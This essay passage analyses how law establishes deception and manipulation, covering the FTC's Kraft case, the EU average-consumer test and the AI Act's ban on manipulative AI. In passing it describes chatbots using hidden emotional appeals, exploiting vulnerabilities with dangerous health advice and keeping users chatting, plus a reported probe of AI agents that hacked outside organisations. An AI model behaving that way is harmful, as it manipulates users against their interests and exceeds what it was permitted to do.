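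In *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992), the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held that the FTC may rely on its own analysis to identify an implied claim if the claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself. Kraft had argued that the FTC should always have to use outside evidence, such as surveys, because viewers differ in education and experience, and five commissioners with legal training may not see an advertisement as the public does. The court disagreed, saying that implied claims range from the obvious to the barely discernible.

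The ruling gives less support for judging messages by reading them than it may seem to. The court asked only whether substantial evidence supported the FTC's findings, not whether it would have reached the same ones. It also accepted that there was a compelling policy case for requiring outside evidence. According to Andrews and Maronick (1995), the FTC often gives such evidence substantial weight in cases about implied claims, even though the law doesn't require it.

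Experienced readers also disagreed about another set of Kraft advertisements, which showed children posing for a class photograph and didn't mention imitation slices. The administrative judge who first heard the case thought the ads also implied that Kraft's slices had more calcium than imitations. The commissioners disagreed, partly because the outside evidence didn't support the judge's reading.

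### Would people have bought the cheese anyway?

The FTC's requirement that a claim be material concerns the claim's effect on consumers' choices. In its policy statement, the agency explains that consumers are injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception. But it often presumes that a claim is material instead of measuring its effect, for example when the company stated the claim outright or the claim is about health.

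In the Kraft case, the two sides disagreed about what evidence would show whether the calcium claim mattered to buyers. The FTC cited a survey in which 71% of people said that calcium was a very or extremely important reason for buying the slices. Kraft replied that this showed only that people cared about calcium, not that they would have acted differently had they known that a slice contained 70% of the calcium in five ounces of milk. In Kraft's own survey, only 1.7% said that they would stop buying the slices if they knew this. The court sided with the FTC, which also had expert testimony that consumers would prefer a slice with all the calcium in five ounces of milk.

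Kraft asked the better question, but its survey didn't really answer it. People aren't very good at predicting what they would do, and someone who wouldn't stop buying the slices might still buy fewer or never have started. The FTC also pointed out that sales had risen during the campaign, although Kraft's slices cost about 40% more than imitations. But the sales figures don't show how much of the increase came from the false claims and how much from the rest of the advertisement, such as the mother and her blue-eyed daughter. An experiment could have isolated the effect of the false claims by randomly showing some people the original commercial and others a version that stated the calcium content clearly, then offering both groups a choice of slices.

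The FTC uses intent as evidence, although it isn't one of the agency's three conditions. If a company meant to convey a message, the FTC presumes that consumers could reasonably have taken that message from the ad and that it mattered to them. Kraft's internal documents showed that it had designed the commercials to suggest that its slices were better than imitations. Kraft had also kept running them after a television network, its own advertising agency and a consumer group raised concerns. One executive recommended leaving the wording alone because it was helping sales. Intent is reasonable evidence about the audience because companies study their customers, but a company can be wrong about what persuades them.

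### The EU's average consumer

European consumer law also does not require a survey. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices likely to make an "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, take a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have taken. The European Commission (2025), in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, notes that the test is not statistical, so nobody has to prove that a practice misled a certain percentage of people. Courts and authorities use their own judgement to decide how the average consumer would typically react, though the Commission advises them to draw on behavioural research.

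An experiment can inform a court's decision without settling it. Suppose one shows that 30% of people who click on "Start free trial" don't realise that they will have to pay after a week. Two judges who accept that figure might still disagree about how much care to expect from customers. One might think that those people should have read the next line, while the other might think that a reasonably careful person could easily miss it.

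In a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice held that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions. The court had earlier held that even accurate information can mislead people if a trader presents it badly.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act goes beyond trade and bans some manipulation by AI systems directly. Article 5(1)(a) combines several notions that philosophers usually treat as rival definitions:

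| Part of the clause | Closest definition | Natural evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Technique:** "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | Technique list, with elements of bypassing and intent | What the system shows people, and how it works |
| **Objective** of "materially distorting" behaviour | Intent | Design documents, or tests of what the system does when its incentives change |
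| *or* **effect** of doing so | Counterfactual | Experiments on users, or records of what they do |
| **Impaired decision:** reducing people's ability to make an informed choice | Bypassing | Tests of whether users understand their options and weigh them properly |
| **Different choice:** a decision they "would not have otherwise taken" | Counterfactual | Comparison with a baseline |
| **Significant harm**, actual or reasonably likely | None of the four | Injuries, financial losses or psychological damage |

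A regulator needs to establish only one of the objective and the effect, but must also establish everything else in the table, along with a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. Harm has more to do with when manipulation is wrong than with what it is. A chatbot could manipulate someone into buying a slightly worse toaster without breaking this rule.

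The Commission interprets "purposefully" loosely, although the word seems to require intent. It says the ban can apply to a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data, even if no human intended this. The ban doesn't apply to incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. This resembles a test of carelessness, and regulators must still work out what counts as incidental in software that may have no intentions.

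Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, complained that a draft of the Act didn't define manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the final Act still doesn't. They proposed a test based on a system's incentives, its intent and how covert its influence is. They also wanted the ban to cover changes in people's preferences, because a system might change what someone wants long before this affects what they do. The final clause still refers to behaviour and decisions, so a change in how someone rates a belief on a slider would probably not be enough by itself to prove a breach.

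### How much proof the ban requires

Taken literally, the phrase "would not have otherwise taken" requires proof of what a person would have decided without the system's influence, which nobody can observe. The Commission's guidelines borrow an easier test from consumer law. The effect on behaviour need not have happened yet, provided there is enough evidence that the system is likely to cause it or capable of causing it. Regulators can judge this from the circumstances, scientific knowledge and whatever information they have about how the system affects people in practice. An experiment on an audience would be good evidence, but the guidelines don't require one.

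The guidelines are less clear about the baseline. When discussing deception, the Commission compares people's behaviour with what they would have done without the AI system or its deceptive content. When distinguishing manipulation from persuasion, it refers to what they would have decided if they had been fully aware of the influences on them. The two baselines can give different answers. Suppose a shopping assistant uses a hidden emotional appeal to sell someone a bicycle helmet. She wouldn't have bought one without the assistant, but she might have bought it even if she had known about the appeal, because she needed a helmet.

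Regulators should normally consider the average member of the group that the system affects. That is difficult if a chatbot says something different to every user, so the Commission also allows regulators to consider particular people. An experiment can't show what one user would otherwise have done, so it is important that regulators can rely on what a system is *capable* of doing.

One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise without resting or drinking water. If the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow this advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions, the system would violate the ban even if the provider meant well. A transcript could show the dangerous advice, but regulators would still need evidence that the chatbot exploited a vulnerability rather than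 made a mistake. The Commission says that systems that incidentally make things up may fall outside the ban, particularly if the provider has warned users and added safeguards.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court could require stronger evidence that people would otherwise have chosen differently. The Commission says regulators should interpret the bans narrowly, because breaking them can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

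### Amendments and enforcement by late 2026

The bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act have applied since February 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas (2026), describes no changes to the clause on manipulation. The amendment added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual deepfakes. Jarovsky (2026) reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that these bans took effect on 2 December.

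The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026). In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. If that was the first real test, regulators had probably not yet brought a major case about manipulation, and it is still unclear how much evidence they will need in practice.

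### Liability is not a definition

These rules show that institutions can combine evidence from wording, intent and audiences without first agreeing on what manipulation is. But legislators wrote most of them to protect consumers and competitors from misleading trade, and a rule can do that well without being a good definition of manipulation. Under the FTC's standard, for example, the salesman who sincerely but wrongly warns a family about arsenic could be as liable as the one who lies to them.

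The rules also leave out much of what people call manipulative. Irving doesn't break advertising law by making Tonya feel guilty about her weekend plans. Even the AI Act may not cover companion apps that keep users talking after they say goodbye, because an extra minute of chat is hardly significant harm. A regulator would have to show more serious harm, such as the emotional dependence the Commission warns about in its guidelines.
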